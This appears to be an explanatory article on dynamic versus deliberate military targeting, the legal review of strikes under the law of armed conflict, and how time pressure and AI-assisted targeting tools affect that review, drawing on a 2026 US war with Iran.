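# Time pressure in dynamic targeting and the speed of machine legality review

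## What are deliberate and dynamic targeting, and what does a legal review check?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon to it. Sometimes staff officers study a target, put it on a list and schedule a strike for a later day. At other times, a drone crew spots something nobody had planned for, and the commander has a few hours or minutes to decide whether to strike. In both cases, someone has to check whether the strike would be legal. This legal review compares the proposed strike with the law of armed conflict (the rules on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law) and with the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when its members may shoot.

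In the US forces, which supply most of the public evidence on this subject, the adviser on such questions is a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer on the commander's staff. *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, a 2021 Lieber Institute article by the geographer Craig Jones, draws on interviews with more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel. It reports that during the Vietnam War, officers kept lawyers out of the rooms where they picked air targets. After the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which US troops killed over 300 civilians, the Pentagon set up a programme on the law of war. In 1977 a treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliged its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". Lawyers first gave systematic advice on air targets in the Gulf War of 1990–91, when they vetted targets that planners had picked in advance.

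The practice developed around planned strikes, but most strikes in the wars that followed were unplanned. Todd Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, writes that the vast majority of US targeting in the previous 20 years was dynamic. He was a Navy judge advocate who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016. Jones puts the dynamic share at about 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State from 2014.

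### Timing separates the two kinds

The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, defines deliberate targeting as planning strikes on known targets, with full vetting, early enough to schedule them. It defines dynamic targeting as striking targets that the force found or selected too late for the schedule, which usually covers the current 24 hours.

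Deliberate targets are either scheduled or on-call. Scheduled targets have a set time of attack, while on-call targets have a planned attack but no set time, because the force is waiting for them to appear. Dynamic targets are either unscheduled or unanticipated. Unscheduled targets are already on a target list but did not make the current plan, while unanticipated targets are ones nobody expected to be there. The difference between unscheduled and unanticipated targets matters to a reviewer because analysts have normally built a file on the former but may be starting from a video feed for the latter.

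Whether targeting is deliberate or dynamic depends on whether planners learn of a target in time to put it into the ordinary air plan. They can do this for most mobile targets, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* (2019) rejects the common assumption that deliberate targeting is for stationary targets and dynamic targeting is for mobile ones. If fighters gather in a house this afternoon and will leave by evening, a strike on them there is dynamic even though the house does not move.

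A time-sensitive target needs an immediate response because it is dangerous or will soon be out of reach. In US doctrine, only the joint force commander can give a target this status, though many writers use the phrase for any dynamic target. The usual example is a mobile ballistic missile that the force knows about but has not located. The force has to strike the missile dynamically once it appears, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staffs to plan for it in detail beforehand.

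The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Mark Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors commanders in Army exercises, complains in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that neither joint nor Army doctrine draws a clear line. It is unclear, for example, whether a strike counts as deliberate if planners selected the target but a different sensor found it and a different weapon hit it than planned. Odom adds that divisions in those exercises all abandon their deliberate plan on the day and strike dynamically. He seems to be right that the line is unclear, but for legal purposes the label matters less than how much of the checking somebody had done before the target appeared.

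The 2018 edition is also no longer current. The Joint Chiefs replaced it in 2024 with an edition that is not public. On the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, current joint publications such as the one on targeting open only with a military access card. ALSSA's detailed manual on dynamic strikes, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), also has restricted distribution. The Air Force has reissued its own doctrine, and the U.S. Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* lists both kinds of targeting and the law of war among the updated topics. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated August, still includes the same six-step sequence for dynamic and time-sensitive targets, along with an hour on the law of war and an hour on estimating collateral damage. However, outsiders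 cannot check whether the new joint edition changed the wording on legal review.

### The six steps of a dynamic strike

The six steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone over a town films four men loading long tubes onto a pickup truck.

In the find step, analysts decide whether they are looking at a target that needs dynamic treatment, a target that can wait for the deliberate process, or no target at all. If it is not a target, they drop it or add it to the list of places the force must not strike. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. In the fix step, they point more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They want "positive identification" and an estimate of how long the truck will stay within reach. In the track step, they keep it in view. If the drone loses the truck behind a row of warehouses, the analysts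 have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

Doctrine places the legal check in the fourth step, called "target". Operations staff validate the target, which includes checking whether a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement and whether any other restriction applies. They also choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage, clear the airspace and present options to whoever has the authority to approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can be time-consuming because there are so many requirements to satisfy. The next step, "engage", consists of transmitting the order, carrying out the strike and monitoring it. Afterwards the staff assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

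Formally, the lawyer enters at step four. In practice, the truck case depends on whether the objects are mortar tubes or drainpipes. That question is answered, rightly or wrongly, at step two, and a lawyer who arrives later has to work from that answer. The steps can also run in parallel to save time. At the extreme, an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may go from finding to striking on its own, with what the Joint Chiefs describe as a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". That may leave very little time for a separate legal opinion.

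### What the reviewer checks

A legal review mainly checks a proposed strike against three rules of the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I contains the standard text of all three. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it accepts versions of the rules as binding.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. An object such as a bridge or a house becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Positive identification matters so much because whether anyone may attack a truck depends on what it is carrying.

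If the target is lawful, the reviewer next checks proportionality. An attack may not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from it. There is no formula for comparing the two, and the same three expected civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on a lone sentry but not in one on a missile launcher about to fire on a city. The reviewer judges the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach, nor does a lucky one excuse recklessness.

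The rule of precautions governs how attackers reach the decision to strike. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, for instance by using a smaller bomb or waiting until a targeted truck has left a market. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time available.

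Rules of engagement cannot authorize anything the law forbids, but they often add restrictions for reasons of policy or diplomacy. For example, they may require a more senior commander to order any strike above a certain level of expected civilian harm. An officer may therefore lack the authority to order a strike that is lawful.

Two tools inform the legal review, but neither determines whether a strike is lawful. One is the collateral damage estimate, a prediction of the civilian harm that a given weapon would cause at a given place. Staff start with the proposed weapon and aimpoint, then use intelligence, past experience and computer models to predict the effects on the surroundings and the number of civilians present. Huntley warns that the method does not account for passers-by who turn up unexpectedly, or for secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off ammunition in a cellar. The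 estimate also supplies only the expected civilian harm for the proportionality comparison, so someone must still judge the target's military value.

The other tool is the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals. Checking a location against it is quick, but an attack on a listed site isn't always unlawful, because the site may be listed for policy reasons. Germany made this point in a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has since replaced that edition, but the point applies to any such list. The greater concern for civilians is that a protected site may be missing from the list. A clinic that opened last week in a school basement has the same protection as a hospital that has been listed for years, even if nobody has added the clinic yet.

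### The lawyer asks and the commander decides

In Huntley's account, the commander alone makes the final decision on a target and bears responsibility for obeying the law. Judge advocates do not approve targets and cannot veto them. They mostly ask questions, such as how recent the intelligence is, how reliable the source is, and what connects the targeted man to the enemy force. Huntley used to ask analysts for "specific and articulable facts", and he found that making someone explain aloud why a target was lawful either confirmed the case or exposed a gap in it. He also asked whether another munition would do the job with less harm to civilians.

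Legal review doesn't work if the lawyer arrives only moments before the strike. Huntley thinks a judge advocate has to attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor, and that one who waits in an office for questions has failed. He is drawing on his own experience and describing his own profession, so his view warrants some caution.

According to Jones's interviews for the Lieber Institute article, commanders often treated legal advice as permission and asked their lawyers "can we go ahead?" At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, the lawyers and other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other, and the commander authorised a strike once every paddle showed green. That looks much like a veto, whatever the doctrine. But Jones also documents a case in Afghanistan in which a lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy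 should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. Jones also found that lawyers were extensively and routinely involved in deliberate targeting, but that their role in dynamic targeting was more limited and ad hoc, and events sometimes bypassed them altogether.

### Self-defence strikes

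A self-defence strike answers an attack, or a demonstrated intent to attack. Huntley stresses that these are dynamic strikes with fewer procedural steps, and that self-defence is a justification rather than a third category of targeting. The staff often need no formal collateral damage estimate. A specially trained soldier on the ground, such as the controller who directs the aircraft, may do a rougher one. The highest-ranking person on the spot may have authority to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. A judge advocate is usually in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft, but not beside the officer requesting the strike.

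The law does not shrink with the paperwork. Proportionality still applies, and so does the duty to take feasible precautions.

Self-defence is easy to establish when troops are under fire, but harder when it depends on judging someone's intent. A former officer told *The New York Times* that his task force read "hostile intent" broadly enough to cover cases such as a car driving towards a US position from some miles away. Huntley replies that he would have wanted more evidence, such as an intercepted conversation about an attack or a record of the car ferrying fighters to the front. The reporters also alleged that some strike teams deliberately mislabelled offensive strikes as self-defence to escape the slower process. Whether or not the allegation is true, teams have an incentive to do this because strikes labelled as self-defence get less checking.

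Strikes in defence of partner forces, which the Pentagon calls collective self-defence, also need prior authorisation from the president or the secretary of defense. Commanders can then delegate that authority.

### Manifestly unlawful orders and arguable strikes

A reasonable officer might approve or refuse the strikes discussed so far. A manifestly unlawful order, by contrast, is so plainly illegal that an ordinary person receiving it would recognise that. An order to shoot prisoners is the textbook example. The term comes from the law on obedience, under which a subordinate who carries out such an order cannot escape punishment by saying that a superior gave it. Lieutenant William Calley tried that defence after My Lai, and a US court-martial convicted him of murder in 1971.

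The threshold is deliberately high because armies do not want soldiers debating every order. An order can therefore be unlawful without being manifestly unlawful. For example, a strike on a fuel depot beside a block of flats may well be illegal, but nobody can tell from the order alone. Its legality depends on how many people are at home, how much the enemy needs the fuel, and whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would be enough.

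Someone who hears an order to kill prisoners can recognise the crime as soon as they understand the order. Judging the depot case takes longer, because the reviewer must collect and weigh the facts, and thinking harder cannot supply a missing fact. But recognising even a flagrant crime can require someone to check the facts, since "Hit the building at these coordinates" sounds the same whether the building is a barracks or a working hospital.

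Machine legality review uses software to judge whether an order or a proposed strike is lawful. The people deciding may treat the result as advice, or the order may have to pass the review before it goes ahead.

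## How much time is there to review a strike?

A reviewer may have months to consider a strike, or minutes, or no chance to see it before the weapon fires.

Deliberate targeting allows the most time. On 2 March 2026, two days into the US war with Iran, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the opening attacks followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) published the briefing transcript as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, describes a more ordinary case, in which staff identify and locate the target days or weeks ahead. These periods cover the planning as a whole, and a lawyer may spend only an hour on a file that took analysts months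 to build.

Dynamic targeting leaves at most a day to review a strike, and often only hours or minutes. The staff may have very few minutes when a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel, fires and drives back in. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That time has to cover everything from finding the target to hitting it, so the legal review gets only part of it.

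Some defensive fire leaves only seconds for review. Automated air defences can shoot down an incoming missile without human action, although people set limits beforehand on what the system may engage, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. People have to make any legal judgement when they set those limits, because there is no time to consult a lawyer once a missile is incoming. Tollast and colleagues imagine a similar process in attack, in which a drone investigates an object that a satellite has detected and sends its coordinates straight to an artillery unit.

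### The tempo of the war with Iran

The 2026 war supplies the best recent figures on how many strikes a large force may have to review. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by Caine's count. The total passed 1,700 within 72 hours, as Phillips (2026) reported in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*. It stood at about 6,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and at over 13,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, the 38th day. Dividing the increases by the days between them gives these rough averages:

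| Period | Total struck by the end | Average per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Days 2–3 | over 1,700 | 350 | 4 minutes |
| Days 4–13 | about 6,000 | 430 | 3 minutes |
| Days 14–38 | over 13,000 | 280 | 5 minutes |

The first day was exceptional. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, but the pace could jump again at short notice. Just before the ceasefire, on 7 April, US forces carried out more than 800 strikes, according to *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026), an article for the Pentagon's news service.

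In a briefing on 8 April, Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets that "popped up on the battlefield" (CNN, *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached*, 2026). That is a little under a third, or roughly 105 a day, whereas Jones gives a share of 85% for the campaign against the Islamic State. Iran is a state whose bases, factories and headquarters American analysts had studied for years, so one would expect a lower share.

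Some of the other 9,000 or so were probably not planned long in advance. Lopez describes dynamic targets as ones that appear once aircraft are already in the air, which is narrower than the doctrinal definition. If CENTCOM counted that way, the 9,000 would include a target that analysts found in the morning and a jet hit after taking off at noon, although under joint doctrine it might well be dynamic. Staff could also have added new targets to the ordinary schedule during the five weeks of fighting. The 9,000 figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of strikes that got full vetting.

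### Generated, processed or struck

Other daily figures from this war concern the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds on one map and helps staff manage targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

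"Process" could mean anything from marking a vehicle on a screen to completing a target file, but it doesn't mean "strike". Yet *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told her the models let America identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. CENTCOM's announced totals, which peak at about 1,000 targets in a day, fit the claim about processing much better. Hitting 5,000 would also require the aircraft, the munitions and the approvals. The official may have been talking about what the system could support in theory.

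Sources also use the figure of 1,000 for different things. Caine used it for targets struck on one day. The political scientist Sarah Shoker and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets per day in Iran. Targets generated and targets struck are different quantities, because staff can reject a generated target or leave it on a list for weeks.

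It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the first day's total. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped the US strike ten times as many targets as had been possible without it. But Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the thousand "doesn't have to be because of AI". In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she explains that the language models speed up the steps before a decision, while other tools pick objects out of images. Tollast and colleagues call the tempo the highest sustained since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that US forces had managed something like it long before Maven existed.

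The larger change may be in how many people work on targeting. Vision of Humanity reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people in 2003. If that comparison is even roughly right, fewer people now look at each target.

The relevant number for a legal reviewer is how many proposed strikes arrive for review, including those the commander then refuses, and none of these figures measures it. A count of targets struck leaves out the refusals, but it may also overstate the number of decisions, since one order can cover several targets at the same base.

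### Where the 86 seconds come from

A thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision", according to the War on the Rocks article, and commentators have widely repeated the claim. Vision of Humanity makes the same calculation for a Maven goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and gets one decision every 3.6 seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a thousand strikes spread evenly over it come about 86 seconds apart. That interval doesn't show how long a reviewer spent on each strike, because several strikes can be under review at the same time.

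The time for each target depends on how many reviews go on at once. If 20 teams work in parallel around the clock, each team gets a new target every 20 × 86.4 seconds, which is 1,728 seconds, or about 29 minutes. The calculation also works in the other direction, using a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law:

*targets under review at once = targets arriving per minute × minutes per review*

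A thousand targets a day is about 0.69 a minute. If each review takes 30 minutes, about 21 targets are under review at any moment. That comes to 500 hours of reviewing a day, or 42 lawyers on 12-hour shifts, assuming that each handles one target at a time and takes no breaks. A large military could find that many lawyers.

Targets don't arrive at a steady rate. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war. If each review took 30 minutes, about 38 targets would be under review at once at that pace.

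However, lawyers could have done much of the review for the first day's strikes before that day. Caine mentioned "hundreds of pre-planned targets" that long-range weapons had hit in roughly the first 57 hours. If, for example, 900 of the first thousand targets had been on a list for three months, lawyers could have cleared them at a rate of ten a day. The famous calculation therefore uses the day for which it is probably most misleading, because that day's targets had been prepared the longest.

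The figure of 86 seconds per strike would be right if a single general had to approve all thousand strikes personally as they came up, without sleeping. Extra lawyers would not give him more time. To review strikes in parallel, the force therefore has to delegate decisions as well as hire advisers. Tollast and colleagues write that British commanders and ministers grew used to close involvement in sensitive operations when planned ones came every few weeks and dynamic strikes several times a day. They argue that with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to make most of the decisions. These commanders would have more time for each decision, but less experience and a narrower view of the campaign than their superiors.

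The War on the Rocks article is still right that existing review processes were not built for this tempo. A legal staff that could handle a few strikes a day would fall far behind at a thousand. But the 86-second figure does not show that anyone rushed a particular review. Showing that would require a figure for the time spent on a single target, such as the 20 seconds that Shoker and Dorsey say some Israeli soldiers reportedly had to validate a target in Gaza.

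### Why more reviewers cannot rescue a five-minute target

Throughput is the number of checks a staff completes in a given period. Latency is the time one check takes from start to finish. A force can have high throughput and still be too slow for a particular target, because the check on that target must finish within the decision window, the time between detecting the target and losing the chance to act on it.

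At 105 a day, the dynamic targets in Iran came about 14 minutes apart on average. A single team that needed ten minutes for each review could have kept up with that average. But a ten-minute review is too slow if a launcher will be back in its tunnel five minutes after a drone spots it. Adding more teams doesn't help, because each review still takes ten minutes.

Extra reviewers reduce the delay when targets are waiting in a queue. If three targets appear together and each takes ten minutes to review, one team finishes the third after 30 minutes, while three teams finish all of them in ten. Several people can also divide up a single review, so that one searches the no-strike list while another counts the people in a courtyard. But choosing a weapon, estimating the civilian harm and judging proportionality have to be done in that order, however many people are available.

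The two problems need different remedies. A force with more targets than it can review can train more judge advocates, let more commanders approve strikes, or attack fewer targets. If the window for striking one target is too short, the staff have to speed up the review or finish part of it before the target appears. Sometimes they can lengthen the window instead. A second drone may allow them to follow a truck out of town and strike it on an empty road an hour later, with more time for the review and fewer people nearby.

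AI in the earlier steps could give reviewers more time or less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours, and sometimes even days, into seconds". If software finds a launcher ten minutes sooner, the reviewer could have ten more minutes to think, or the commander could strike ten minutes sooner. Faster detection may also produce more proposals, which would put pressure on reviewers to work faster, and the War on the Rocks article warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

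### What delay costs

If a review takes too long, a dangerous person or weapon can get away. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical senior commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. Striking him would be lawful but would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Both have to answer before he leaves, so a quick legal opinion would not be enough to decide on the strike.

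The best-known real example comes from the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that month that a Predator drone had tracked a convoy thought to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, to a building. Officials wanted jets to bomb it. According to Hersh's sources, General Tommy Franks, then head of CENTCOM, held back because his judge advocate disliked the idea. The drone later fired at a vehicle outside. If Omar was there, he escaped.

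Hersh's sources were unnamed and gave Franks's reasons secondhand. The journalist Chris Woods published a different account in *The Atlantic* in 2015, based partly on what Air Force officers running the air campaign from Saudi Arabia recalled. The officers complained mainly that it was unclear who controlled the drone, which fired without their knowledge while they were preparing to bomb the building.

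Even if Hersh's version is right, a faster review might have changed nothing. A judge advocate who objected to bombing a building full of unidentified people could have raised the same objection in ten seconds. The target can get away because the lawyer answers slowly or because the lawyer says no, and people who complain about legal delay often don't distinguish between the two.

Delay is more dangerous when troops are under fire, because every minute of checking may bring another casualty. This is why self-defence strikes have a shorter procedure. Practitioners made a broader version of the argument to Tollast and colleagues, saying that legal and ethical safeguards slow operations against enemies who don't restrain themselves in the same way, and that this is an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. The argument is serious when a platoon is pinned down by mortars, but much weaker when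 the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

On the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guards compound in Minab, in the south of the country. Tollast and colleagues put the reported deaths at over 150, mostly children. Jones told Democracy Now! in March that a wall had separated the school from the compound for about 13 years, and that half an hour or a few hours of drone footage would have shown the pupils arriving that morning. He thought the staff had relied on old intelligence that nobody rechecked, but he did not yet know why, or whether AI had played a part. Holding back one missile salvo on the morning of a surprise attack might have been a military disadvantage, but planners could have checked the site the week before with almost no disadvantage. By Caine's account, they had been working on these targets for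 months.

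## Does the law ask for less when time is short?

The law of armed conflict requires less in some respects when time is short. It has no separate rules for urgent strikes and sets no minimum time for checking a target. But several of an attacker's duties extend only to what is feasible, and a commander with two minutes can do less than one with two days. The most important prohibitions don't depend on what is feasible, so they apply in full however little time there is.

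### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions attackers must take. It begins with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that this duty is a separate obligation and more than a preamble.

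People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. These precautions can include the timing and direction of an attack. Quéguiner mentions that Allied crews in the Second World War bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges along their length, so that stray bombs would fall in the river rather than on houses. Following the advice about bridges doesn't delay an attack, but waiting for a factory to empty may delay it by days.

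Article 57 also requires planners to follow the proportionality rule. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, planners must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give civilians effective warning, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it is clearly unlawful binds aircrews and tank drivers as well as planners. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large columns. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It found civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners were right to stop but could still be liable for not having doubted the target before the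 first bombs fell.

The duty can apply even after a weapon is in the air. In another case from that war, a pilot released a laser-guided weapon at a radar, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

Although the United States has not ratified the Protocol, its Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also requires "feasible precautions".

### What "feasible" allows

A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The definition leaves open how to weigh a civilian life against a lost opportunity to attack.

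In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians the precaution would save. The disadvantages can include a delay, a greater risk to the attacker's own troops, a smaller chance of hitting the target, or fewer targets reviewed by the same staff. Wolf adds that this comparison is looser than the proportionality test, and there is no common unit for the two sides.

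Suppose a drone needs four minutes to circle back for a second look at a truck. If the driver has parked for the night, the delay does almost no harm and the commander must order the second look. If the truck carries rockets and the crew is about to fire them at a town, waiting four minutes may lead to more deaths than the second look would prevent.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to every duty:

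| Duty | Effect of having less time |
|---|---|
| Verify the target | Fewer checks may be feasible |
| Choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm | Fewer options may be feasible |
| Warn civilians | Attackers may omit a warning if circumstances do not permit one |
| Cancel or suspend once the illegality is apparent | None |
| Never attack civilians deliberately | None |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | None |

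Wolf states that military disadvantage cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians, and that an attack made without a given precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

In practice, though, the fixed duties depend on the flexible ones. A commander who has not looked into a courtyard may expect it to be empty and will then judge the expected harm to be small. If lack of time could excuse any failure to look, the ban on excessive harm would protect very few people.

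Quéguiner sets a minimum standard that still applies when time is short. He accepts that when a target appears suddenly, staff may use a faster analysis with criteria agreed beforehand, but it must still leave room for practical precautions. If there is doubt, the attackers must get more information before they strike, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. So doing everything feasible does not by itself make a strike lawful. If the only check possible in 90 seconds is a glance at a blurred image, a commander who is still guessing afterwards has to let the target go.

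### What the commander knew at the time

Lawyers judge a targeting decision on the information available when the commander made it. They usually trace this rule to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who commanded the retreat through northern Norway in late 1944. Rendulic mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him closely, so his men drove the people of Finnmark out and burned their homes to deny the Soviets shelter.

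An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic on that charge in 1948, although it convicted him of other crimes. The tribunal found it sufficient that he could honestly have concluded, on the facts as they appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary, and it did not decide whether it really had been.

The Rendulic rule matters a great deal for hurried strikes, because a commander with two minutes to decide will often be wrong about something. Taken alone, however, it would reward commanders for staying ignorant. Modern statements of the rule therefore cover how commanders used the information within reach. The US manual requires decisions in good faith on the available information. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), this includes a duty to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable. Wolf quotes a stricter version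 from the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee said commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

Information also goes out of date. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the planning and the attack, the attackers must check that nothing has changed. The US manual lists periodic review of previously approved targets as a possible precaution. If Jones was right to suspect that nobody had rechecked the old intelligence on the Minab school, the Rendulic rule alone would not settle the case, because an investigator would also have to ask whether a recheck had been feasible at any point during the months of planning.

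### How certain must the attacker be?

Even a careful check often leaves some doubt. Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", and Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. Read literally, these articles would rule out nearly every hurried strike.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the literal reading because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. They also reject a single threshold at which a commander is "certain enough", and want the commander to assess the situation as a whole. They express the relationships between the relevant factors as formulae but warn readers not to use them to calculate the answer. They decline to endorse or reject any standard such as "more likely than not".

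One of their examples is someone digging a hole beside a road who may be planting a bomb. A commander using their approach might ask whether a convoy is due in five minutes, whether a drone can keep watching, and who else is nearby. Depending on the answers, the same degree of doubt could permit a strike or rule it out.

Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, also prefers a standard that varies with the situation, but he wants the law to specify how much information a commander needs. Corn, a former US Army officer who advised on the law of war, borrows the idea from American search-and-seizure law, which requires police to have more information for a more serious intrusion. An officer may pat down a suspect for weapons on fairly limited grounds, but can rarely search a home without a warrant. He likes the comparison partly because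 police officers also have to decide quickly.

The military decisions he has in mind range from lengthy staff planning to a rifleman's split-second choice. He cites a Marine battalion commander in Afghanistan who told his men that they had about three seconds to decide, one for the legal question, "Can I", and two for "Should I".

Under Corn's analogy, a more serious intrusion requires more information, so a strike that would kill somebody should require the most, even when there is little time to collect it. Only the danger of waiting could justify acting on less. Corn doesn't claim that the analogy is perfect, and he opposes applying police rules to the battlefield.

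Quéguiner is stricter than either. He thinks a commander must be convinced that the target is military, and must definitely know who the person is when attacking a named individual. He therefore criticises reported US strikes in Iraq in 2003 on buildings where the evidence indicated with only relative certainty that some senior Iraqi leader was present.

Wolf imagines a system that identifies members of an armed group by ten features, and supposes that 90% of the people with all ten are members. A force that struck 100 such people on this basis alone should expect to hit ten who are not members. No agreed rule determines whether 90% is enough to permit a strike.

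If the required certainty is fixed, a hurried commander has to let more targets go, whereas a variable standard sometimes allows action on weaker evidence because waiting is dangerous. Schmitt and Schauss seem right that the variable standard describes practice better, but it is easier to abuse, since it is hard to prove afterwards that a commander acted on too little evidence. The term "time-sensitive target" adds to the problem because it covers both a launcher about to fire and a man about to leave a building, although delay could kill people in the first case and may only lose an opportunity in the second.

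### When the attacker creates the urgency

Sometimes the attacker causes the lack of time. A force may decide to strike a thousand targets on the first day of a war, or buy software that proposes targets faster than its staff can check them. Its lawyers could then argue that nobody had time to do more.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that a party cannot use a lack of time for verification as an excuse if its own choice of an AI-enabled method caused it. The briefing accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, but argues that the concept is "not infinitely elastic".

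Human Rights Watch campaigns for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and it supports this point with legal scholarship rather than a court ruling. The treaty definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time and makes no exception for those the attacker created, so a government could argue that an officer with 20 seconds need only do what is possible in 20 seconds.

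That may be a good defence for the officer, but it is a much weaker one for whoever designed the process. Article 57 also binds people who plan attacks, and Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including the choice of method for sorting people into targets and non-targets. Suppose a force can use a slow method that relies on people or a fast one that relies on AI, and the slow one misidentifies fewer civilians. Choosing the slow method is then a precaution, which the force must take if it is feasible. Wolf stresses that AI need not be the less accurate method. This rule is somewhat narrower than the one Human Rights Watch proposes, because planners could still defend the fast method by showing that the slow one would have had a very high military cost. But they would have to justify their decision to work so fast, and could not simply cite the deadline that resulted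 from it.

Better technology can also raise the standard of care. Quéguiner argues that a state that owns the most precise weapons must use them when practicable, but that no state has to buy them. Critics object that this holds rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on each side's means, and that the purpose of the law is to protect civilians.

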